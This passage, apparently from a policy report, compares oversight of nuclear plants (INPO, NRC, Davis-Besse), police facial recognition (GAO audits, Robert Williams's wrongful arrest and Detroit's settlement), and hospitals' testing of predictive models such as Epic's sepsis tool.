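Operators also gained experience over the years, and INPO probably made that experience more useful by spreading it. Members must report incidents to INPO, the most urgent within six working days, and must act on its most important recommendations. A company with one reactor can therefore learn from faults at all the others.

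INPO has weaker evidence that particular campaigns worked. Scrams caused by generator problems rose from about two a year across the industry to about five, so INPO began special inspections in 2004. By 2007 it thought the trend had stabilised and might be improving. With numbers this small, a bad year or two would often be followed by better ones even without the inspections.

From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. The three largest owners came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for less time.

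Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. On several measures, safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation. Hausman's summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), said more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

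Hausman's explanation is that a company selling electricity at market prices loses income whenever its reactor is offline, so it has a strong reason to avoid incidents that would shut the reactor down. This incentive protects best against faults that stop production quickly, and less against slow damage that a company can ignore while the reactor keeps running.

Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO and were regulated by the NRC, so Hausman's comparison provides little evidence about the effect of either organisation. It is evidence that owners' incentives also mattered. It does not show that larger companies are safer, because many reactors moved to bigger owners and into competitive markets at the same time.

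Consolidation came too late to explain the early progress. INPO reported in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, its lowest rating, for more than a decade, so no plant had that rating when most of the sales took place. Most likely, INPO and the NRC together raised the weakest operators to a common standard, growing experience helped, and the new owners later added to the improvement.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

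In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing one of the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped to one side. They then found a hole of 20 to 30 square inches in the lid. It went through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining. The lining had held back the reactor's high-pressure water, although it was not designed to, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

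The tube had cracked and leaked cooling water. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and the acid ate away the steel. If the lining had burst, the reactor could have lost its cooling water, as happened at Three Mile Island.

GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) called the corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Accredited training, regular peer inspections and the same insurance arrangements as other plants did not prevent it.

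The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The industry had known about such leaks for decades. In 1993, it and the NRC considered whether a leaking tube could cause extensive corrosion of the lid, and both decided that this was unlikely because routine inspections would find a leak in time. Tests showed that the acid could eat through up to four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew about the results. Davis-Besse had underestimated corrosion from leaks at least twice before.

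Peer review offers little protection against a mistake that all the peers share. Visiting experts can notice that one plant does a job worse than others, but they are less likely to question an assumption that their own plants rely on. INPO meant its lowest rating for plants with a substantially reduced margin of safety, but it had given no plant that rating since at least 1997, including Davis-Besse in the years just before the discovery.

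FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, also showed too little restraint. After dangerous cracks were found at another plant in 2001, the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running until a refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it operate until 16 February 2002.

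The NRC's ratings had not revealed the problem either. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the agency announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's best-performing plants on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems behind the damage.

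INPO called Davis-Besse a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, to regularly assess its own respect for safety, and to investigate abnormal signs that nobody could readily explain. Inspectors checked that each plant had done so. In 2003 INPO also began specialist visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type. These steps addressed the faults the task force had found, but they came after the lid had corroded.

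### Conditions that other industries may lack

Three features of the nuclear industry made INPO's methods easier to apply. The first is the small number of operators. INPO's budget is about $5 million per member, and each employee who monitors performance follows only about six stations. The chief executives can also know one another personally, which makes a poor rating more embarrassing.

Shared risk gives members a reason to accept intrusive inspections. An accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them and trigger the payments required by law. Companies in most other industries have less to lose from a rival's failure, and may even gain from it.

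The third is the NRC's power to close plants. INPO can withhold approval and warn directors and insurers, but it cannot order a shutdown. The NRC used this power at Peach Bottom, and the company replaced much of its nuclear leadership. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had a shutdown order ready but agreed to wait.

New companies may test all three features. According to Gallier, INPO has had little contact with some firms developing new reactors, many of which plan very small ones. Firms that use either of the NRC's two established licensing routes will have to meet its training rule. Others are seeking authorisation through a pilot programme at the Department of Energy, and in January 2026 INPO had not decided what its role there would be. Some developers want to protect their designs from competitors, so INPO is drawing up the confidentiality agreements it needs before it can discuss those designs.

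The NRC is reducing its routine inspections. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, will cut inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Its stated reasons were better operator performance, new technology and instructions from Congress and the president. For 2025 it put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, while INPO put just under 70% of its stations, including some abroad, in its category of least concern. The reactors earned those ratings under longer inspections, so the ratings are weak evidence of how operators will perform under shorter ones.

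## Facial recognition in police departments

Facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with stored photos and picks out the most similar faces. US police use it to find suspects and sometimes victims. Many police officers could run face searches before their departments had written any rules for them, whereas reactor operators need a licence and hundreds of hours in a simulator. As of 2023, no federal law required training even for agents of the Justice and Homeland Security departments.

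### Why a match is only a lead

A search starts with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. The software measures the face, compares it with every photo in a database and ranks the closest ones. The database may contain mug shots, driver's licence photos or, in some commercial services, billions of pictures from sources such as social media. An examiner then reviews the candidates and decides whether to send any to the investigator.

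The software measures resemblance, so if the culprit's photo is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. If the software mistook one stranger for another once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 250,000 mug shots would produce two or three false matches on average. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes.

Poor images add to the problem. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the newspaper that nobody had independently tested it as police typically use it, with blurry stills and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. In 2019 federal tests, some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, although a few programs showed no detectable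 difference.

The examiner is a weak safeguard because people are bad at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike. Examiners may also trust the computer too much (automation bias). In a 2012 study, fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints that a computer had placed at the top of its list.

A witness may not catch a false match either. The software has already found somebody who looks like the culprit, so a witness who sees that person's photo in a line-up is likely to choose it. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes Philip Mayor, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who described this as using a computer "to create a rigged lineup". The witness's choice may not be independent evidence, since it may come from the same resemblance as the match.

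### Free trials, state systems and help from other agencies

Some officers got facial recognition tools without their headquarters knowing. Staff at three federal agencies, including the Secret Service, used free trial accounts with the vendor Clearview AI, and senior officials told them to stop after finding out. In 2021, GAO found that 14 federal agencies had used outside organisations' systems in criminal investigations, and only one knew which systems its employees used. Officials at another agency first said that their staff used none, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches, according to FEDweek.

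Local police can often use someone else's facial recognition system. A police force in Michigan can ask the state police to run a search, or get access to a desktop tool and search mug shots itself. A town with five officers therefore does not have to buy anything, and its council may never see a contract. Hundreds of departments in Michigan and Florida can use statewide systems, but the Post could not establish how many do. While seeking investment, Clearview said it had 3,100 police departments as customers, which would be over a sixth of all US law enforcement agencies.

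Detroit bought its own facial recognition software in 2017 for $1 million and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Its police can also run searches for other forces. Detroit's current rules require each of those forces to sign an agreement and acknowledge that a match is not an identification. If a force breaks the rules, Detroit must suspend that force's requests until it complies.

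### Untrained searches at seven federal agencies

Large agencies also let untrained staff use facial recognition. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which used four outside services between October 2019 and March 2022. Six of the agencies reported about 63,000 searches, and they ran about 60,000 of these when they had no training requirement for facial recognition.

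The true number of searches was higher. Customs and Border Protection had no figures, and one vendor, Marinus Analytics, did not log face searches, although it said it could start logging them if a customer asked.

| Agency | Training rule in April 2023 | What GAO found | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations | Required from March 2021 | 15 of 106 users searched before finishing the training | Annual check of account holders from June 2024 |
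| FBI | Recommended for some staff | 10 of 196 users had completed it | Required from December 2023 |
| Marshals Service | Required from February 2023 | Cut active accounts from 103 to three, all held by trained staff | None reported |
| Customs and Border Protection | None | No record of how often staff searched | Stopped using both services and created a required course for any future users |
| Secret Service, Drug Enforcement Administration, and the firearms bureau ATF | None | About 7,700 searches in total | Had already stopped by April 2023 |

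At Homeland Security Investigations, an official was supposed to see proof of training before giving anyone an account. Managers did not know this check had failed until GAO compared training records with search records. Fifteen untrained users had run 569 searches, about a fifth of the total in the period reviewed.

Officials told the FBI's internal ethics council that staff in one unit had to take a 24-hour course before using Clearview, but the bureau only recommended the course. The council was therefore assessing the tool on the false assumption that the training was mandatory.

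GAO did not judge the quality of the courses because there is no national training standard. Its figures show who attended, but not whether attendance prevented mistakes. They also show that an agency with lawyers, privacy officers and an ethics council can still give untrained people access to facial recognition. A small police department has fewer such staff and is less likely to have an outside auditor check its records.

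Most of the agencies corrected the training problems after GAO's report. GAO still listed two recommendations on privacy reviews at the Justice Department as open in January 2026.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a security camera recorded a man stealing watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police had a still from the video but did not know the man's name. A search of the state's facial recognition system returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained state examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked out Robert Williams's driver's licence photo.

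Williams was not the thief. In a later deposition, Coulson explained the choice by pointing to features such as facial hair, lips and cheeks, and said, "I loved the thickness of his cheeks".

Detroit police next put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to someone who worked for the store. This person had seen the theft only on video, but picked Williams. Police then arrested Williams, who denied being the man in the picture.

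Coulson and the store's representative both compared Williams's face with the same video. Neither knew anything else that connected him to the theft. Police might have found the mistake by checking where he was at the time, but they treated the second comparison as confirmation of the first.

According to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit had no facial recognition policy when police requested the search, and Williams's lawsuit alleged that the city had not trained officers in the dangers of misusing the tool. The city's civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved a first policy in 2019. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out this search, and it barred officers from arresting anyone on a match alone.

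Despite that rule, Detroit police made another mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, which the ACLU cites as a visible difference from the suspect in the photo.

### What Detroit agreed to in 2024

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying $300,000 without admitting liability. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Its rules address nearly every step that led to the arrest:

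| What happened to Williams | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter | Searches only for specified violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| A state examiner chose him from hundreds of candidates | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any lead |
| Police put him in a line-up because of the match | A supervisor must first confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect |
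| The line-up included the photo that the search had found | No photo from a facial recognition search in a line-up |
| The person who chose him had only seen a video | Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
| Police arrested him after the match and the line-up | They must have further independent evidence and written approval from two senior officers |

The officer who runs a line-up must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photos one at a time. Seeing them together encourages a witness to choose the closest likeness. Officers must record the session if possible and note how confident the witness is. They must not mention that facial recognition produced a lead.

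The report on each match must describe flaws in the probe image, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also give the age of the suspect's stored photo and the number of other photos of that person in the database. If the database holds eight pictures of a man and only one resembles the culprit, the match is less convincing. Detectives must attach the report to any warrant request based on the match.

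Within a year, Detroit also had to train the detectives who use the tool. A qualified examiner teaches them how a search works, how image quality affects it and why a lead is not an identification. The course also covers studies that found lower accuracy for people with darker skin. Each time detectives request a search, they must state that they have completed the training, and the unit that runs searches must reject requests without this statement.

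The police department's civil rights division also had to review, within 180 days, every arrest or warrant that followed a facial recognition match between February 2017 and August 2023. If the only support for an arrest was a match, or a match and a line-up, the department had to tell the prosecutor.

The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the new protections before then. Misuse of the system is grounds for dismissal. Detroit's 2019 policy already treated a match as only a lead, but the settlement sets out what detectives must do next and lets Williams's lawyers take the city to court if detectives don't comply.

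### Police departments that ignored their own rules

The Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of these departments had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people based on a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of these cases, officers broke their own department's policy. Police described an unsupported result as a "100% match" in one report.

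A single facial recognition arrest without other evidence was enough to place a department among the 15, so this does not mean that two-thirds of all such arrests lacked other evidence. The 23 departments were also not a random sample. Departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest, so the problem could be worse nationally.

In one case in the St. Louis area, two men beat a security guard on a train platform. Months later, a detective used a blurry still of a man in a hood and surgical mask to search a regional database of more than 250,000 mug shots. The system's user manual called for high-quality images, and the city's policy prohibited basing any decision on a search result alone. The search results included Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent link to the scene.

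The guard had a brain injury and told officers he remembered almost nothing. When they showed him six photos, he put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective encouraged him to imagine the men in stocking caps, and he then chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed the complaint.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024, a judge watched a recording of the line-up and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The lead detective admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. He could recognise the problem when a lawyer asked about it, but nobody had made him justify the arrest beforehand.

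Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Police in Miami correctly identified Jason Vernau from a bank's security video and jailed him for three days over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. Vernau had been at the bank that day to cash a genuine cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake, but according to Vernau's lawyer, police never checked it.

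The Washington Post counted eight known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition by January 2025, seven of them of Black people. The ACLU had counted at least 14 by 2026. Both counts are minimums because many defendants never learn that police used the tool. The Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found this in records of more than 1,000 investigations.

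### The case for using it

Police say that facial recognition gives them leads they would otherwise find slowly or not at all. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations longer and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk.

GAO describes two successful cases. In one, investigators had a picture of a man's face from child sexual abuse material. A search led them to a public social media profile, and after further work they found and arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received a 35-year sentence.

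The other case began with an arson attack on a police vehicle in Philadelphia. A search of images from video footage led investigators to a profile that listed its owner's phone number and showed he was in the city that day. They got a warrant for the phone's location data, which put him at the scene, and he later confessed. The location data would probably have exposed a false match, because a stranger's phone would have been somewhere else.

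Federal investigators also used the tool after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and collected location data and social media posts as further evidence.

These cases show that the tool can help solve serious crimes when detectives treat the result as a starting point, but not how often it helps, because agencies choose which successes to describe. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit that they had no figures on how many searches had led to an arrest or conviction.

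### Council approval, state law, vendor terms and lawsuits

Federal grants often pay for police surveillance technology, and police have acquired it without elected leaders knowing. Some cities and counties require police to get approval before they deploy it, and Congress attached a similar requirement for local authorisation to surplus military equipment. *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (Crump, 2021) argues for requiring both local approval for all surveillance technology bought with federal money and a written policy on how police will use it and how the city will judge its effectiveness.

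Approval does little good if councillors barely look at the proposal. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would link the city's surveillance systems. Residents protested when they found out, and the city largely abandoned the centre after spending millions of dollars of federal money. Approval laws may also miss searches that a neighbouring agency runs as a favour, because the local force has not deployed the technology itself. With some 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, Crump doubted that city-by-city reform could solve the problem.

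Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police department has banned facial recognition, although cases that involved earlier searches are still in the courts.

State laws can set the same rules for a village force and a big-city department. At least 15 states restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit. In January 2025, only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose its use. Disclosure gives defence lawyers a chance to challenge a match. Gatlin's lawyer had never heard of police using the technology until he saw it mentioned in the police report. The lawyer then argued that the image was too poor to produce a reliable result.

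Vendors that host the service could require proof of training, log every search and close unused accounts, but they have used these powers sparingly. Clearview trained the Marshals' staff, but it suspended about 100 accounts only after the Marshals asked. The St. Louis manual advised against using poor images, but the system accepted a picture of a half-covered face.

Detroit's settlement is far more specific than any of these measures, and a judge can enforce it. But it applies only to Detroit, lasts four years, and came after three known wrongful arrests. Other police forces face a similar order only if someone they have harmed finds out about the facial recognition search, sues, and bargains for new rules as well as money. Woodbridge, New Jersey, also paid $300,000 to settle a wrongful-arrest suit. Its police had arrested Nijeer Parks after a facial recognition match, even though DNA and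 fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

### Compliance in 2025 and 2026

Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and about 100 in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), which covers the year to 28 December, lists one lead and no policy violations. All nine probe images were of Black males. The department again reported no violations for the first weeks of 2026.

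The police department attributes the decline to its stricter rules, and the ACLU agrees. But searches had already fallen before the settlement took effect at the end of June 2024. At the 2023 rate, Detroit would have run about 50 searches in the first half of 2024, but it ran only 28 in the whole year. Woodruff's arrest and the lawsuits may have made detectives more cautious, or the department may have begun tightening its procedures earlier, since its new report forms are dated December 2023.

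The share of searches that produce a lead has fallen too. In 2020, 60% of 115 requests led to a possible match, compared with one of nine in 2025. Examiners may now reject doubtful candidates that they once forwarded, though nine searches are too few to be sure.

The police department counts its own violations, so its count of zero is weaker evidence than an outside check would be. The audit of old cases could provide better evidence. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary of the findings. The state police wanted $1,000 to produce records of how often Detroit had asked them for searches, although Detroit says its own reports include those requests.

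Wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from police in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail, and her lawsuit alleges that Fargo's police had no evidence to support the facial recognition match (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) links a string of wrongful arrests in Florida to misuse of the tool and careless investigation, including one in Jacksonville that cost an innocent man $45,000.

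Courts may start to enforce a rule that many departments have set for themselves, that officers may use facial recognition matches only as leads. The Post found that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent evidence to support the match. Alain Vizcay Osorio later sued a Florence detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors had dropped the charges. According to the complaint, the department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

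ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage. A trial judge's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and the detective denies wrongdoing. But if other judges agree, officers in the smallest departments could be personally liable for an arrest like Williams's, even where no council, state law or settlement has set conditions.

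## Predictive models in hospitals

Many hospitals use software that predicts which patients are likely to get worse, return after discharge or miss an appointment. These predictive models usually run inside the electronic health record, the system that holds patients' charts, and the company that sells that system often supplies the models. A model that works well on one hospital's patients may work badly on another's, so careful hospitals test models on their own data, which is called local validation.

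Evidence about police facial recognition comes mainly from audits, lawsuits and journalism about particular departments. For hospitals, there is also a federally funded national survey by the American Hospital Association, in which hospitals report how many of their models they have tested.

### Which hospitals test their models

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in the journal Health Affairs. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* that 65% of 2,425 acute-care hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether a model works worse for some patient groups than for others.

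Of the hospitals using predictive models, 79% had models from their record vendor and 24% relied on that vendor alone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Testing was more common at hospitals that had built some of their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a multi-hospital system. Nong and colleagues think hospitals that build models test more because building and testing take similar expertise. If so, the hospitals that depend most on vendors' models are also the least equipped to check them.

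Hospitals tested models that predict inpatients' risks more often than models for billing or outpatient follow-up, perhaps because they wrongly assume that administrative tools are safer. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists other reasons the researchers gave for why hospitals skip tests: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward and a belief that nobody requires testing.

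ONC, the federal office for health information technology, compared the 2023 survey with the next one. The testing columns below show how many of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested most or all of those models.

| Type of hospital | Used models, 2024 | Tested accuracy, 2023 | Tested accuracy, 2024 | Tested bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |
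| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 81% | 65% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% | 61% |

The share of hospitals testing their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% overall but fell slightly at independent hospitals. The gap between independent hospitals and those in hospital systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used models, so the fall may be due to chance.

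Whether a hospital was independent mattered more than its size. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds were only nine points behind the largest ones, probably because many belong to systems that employ data specialists. But the survey counts any test on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could report a test that its system's head office ran mostly on data from city patients.

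Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use models. When the two figures are combined, about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members used models without reporting that they had tested most of them. Many independent hospitals fell outside that 22% only because they had no models.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive models said they had tested at least a few for accuracy, 15% answered "don't know", and few said they had tested none. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, so "don't know" suggests either weak controls or checks done elsewhere. About half of hospitals responded, and the survey did not measure how good the tests were.

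### Generative AI arrives

Generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes and replies to patients, has spread through hospitals faster than predictive models did. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their record system in 2024, including 38.5% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 16.3% of independent hospitals.

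Everson and colleagues also compared hospitals' adoption of generative AI with their use of three practices: testing predictive models for accuracy, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after launch. About a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of these for most of their models. Of the hospitals with one practice, 61% had already adopted generative AI, compared with 40% of those with all three and 28% of those with none.

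Another 40% of the hospitals with all three practices planned to adopt generative AI within a year. Some careful hospitals may therefore have been waiting for better evidence. But the survey did not cover their reasons for waiting, and vendors had a large influence on adoption. Among hospitals with record software from Epic Systems, the market leader, 49% used generative AI, compared with 16% of those with Oracle's.

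By 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The 77% includes tools outside the record system, which the 2024 figure left out. Within the record system, use of generative AI roughly doubled, to 61%.

Small remote hospitals, known as critical access hospitals, are catching up in their use of AI. They were eight percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but not detectably less likely to use generative AI. The most common generative tool, in use at 73% of hospitals, turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Richwine and colleagues report where hospitals got their tools and what they used them for, but not whether the hospitals tested them.

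### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and a coin toss 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

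Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 that did. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

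Epic and the study had measured sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by identifying patients doctors already suspected had sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

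Later tests supported this explanation. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's measured accuracy was 87% with all the data, 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught under 15% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

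Too many alerts can also make staff ignore the correct ones. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, because nurses complained that there were too many. The hospital could pause them because nurses reported the problem and someone had the authority to act on it.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not done the tuning needed before real use. Epic also said that each health system needs to set thresholds for its own staff. The threshold objection is fair for the count of false alarms, but not for the AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold. Epic's position also makes the product's safety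 depend on work by the customer. About two in five hospitals with predictive models did not report testing most of them even for accuracy.

### What an alert threshold does

The threshold is the score at which the software alerts staff. Lowering it catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. Its effects depend on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags.
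- **Specificity** is the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves alone.
- **The sepsis rate** is the share of all patients who develop sepsis.

Suppose a large hospital and a rural one each use the same model to predict sepsis in 1,000 patients. The model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. At the large hospital, 70 patients (7%) develop sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 42. It also flags 10% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or 93. Staff get 135 alerts, and 31% of them are correct.

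At the rural hospital, only 2% of patients develop sepsis. If the hospital raises the threshold, sensitivity in this example falls to 40% and specificity rises to 97% (last row of the table).

| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, original threshold | 70 | 42 | 28 | 93 | 31% |
| Rural, original threshold | 20 | 12 | 8 | 98 | 11% |
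| Rural, higher threshold | 20 | 8 | 12 | 29 | 22% |

With the vendor's software and the large hospital's settings, eight out of nine alerts at the rural hospital would be false. The higher threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the model then misses four more patients with sepsis. Which setting is better depends partly on how many nurses are free to check on patients, and the vendor can't know that.

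### The second version

In November 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that changed two things critics had identified. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new version as trained on each hospital's own data and on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on about 227,000 patient visits at four large health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. This time, Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with the outside results.

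The new version still needs to be adjusted locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients with sepsis. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the old version.

Staff may see far more false alarms than that, because the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that if every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar problem. The model had an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but produced about 24 false alerts for each true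 one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the alerts more accurate.

The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. A hospital with a slow laboratory could have more cases that the model can't assess reliably, however good the model is.

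A hospital shouldn't rely on a calculation like the one above, because the model's specificity can vary between hospitals. It was 96% at MetroHealth in Ohio and 83% at Michigan. A larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were therefore correct, even though it had the lowest sepsis rate of the four systems and a lower rate would otherwise mean more false alarms for each correct alert.

All four systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. None was a small independent hospital. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

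Epic's redesign probably improved accuracy at more hospitals than any local test could have. In August 2025, organisations that run 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one, years after outside researchers had shown its weaknesses.

### Help for smaller hospitals

Even with expert staff, a very small hospital may see too few cases to test a sepsis model. Suppose it treats 600 patients a year and 12 develop sepsis. If the model catches seven of them, its measured sensitivity is 58%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 28% to 85%. If twenty such hospitals pooled their data and got the same result, the range would narrow to about 52% to 65%, but the model could still fail at one hospital without the pooled figure showing it.

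This is the best argument for shared testing services, but evidence that they work is lacking. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points to free software, including some from Epic, that lets a hospital calculate a model's sensitivity and specificity from its own records. This makes testing cheaper, but someone at the hospital still has to prepare the data, interpret the results and decide what to change. The paper gives no figures on how many small hospitals use the software.

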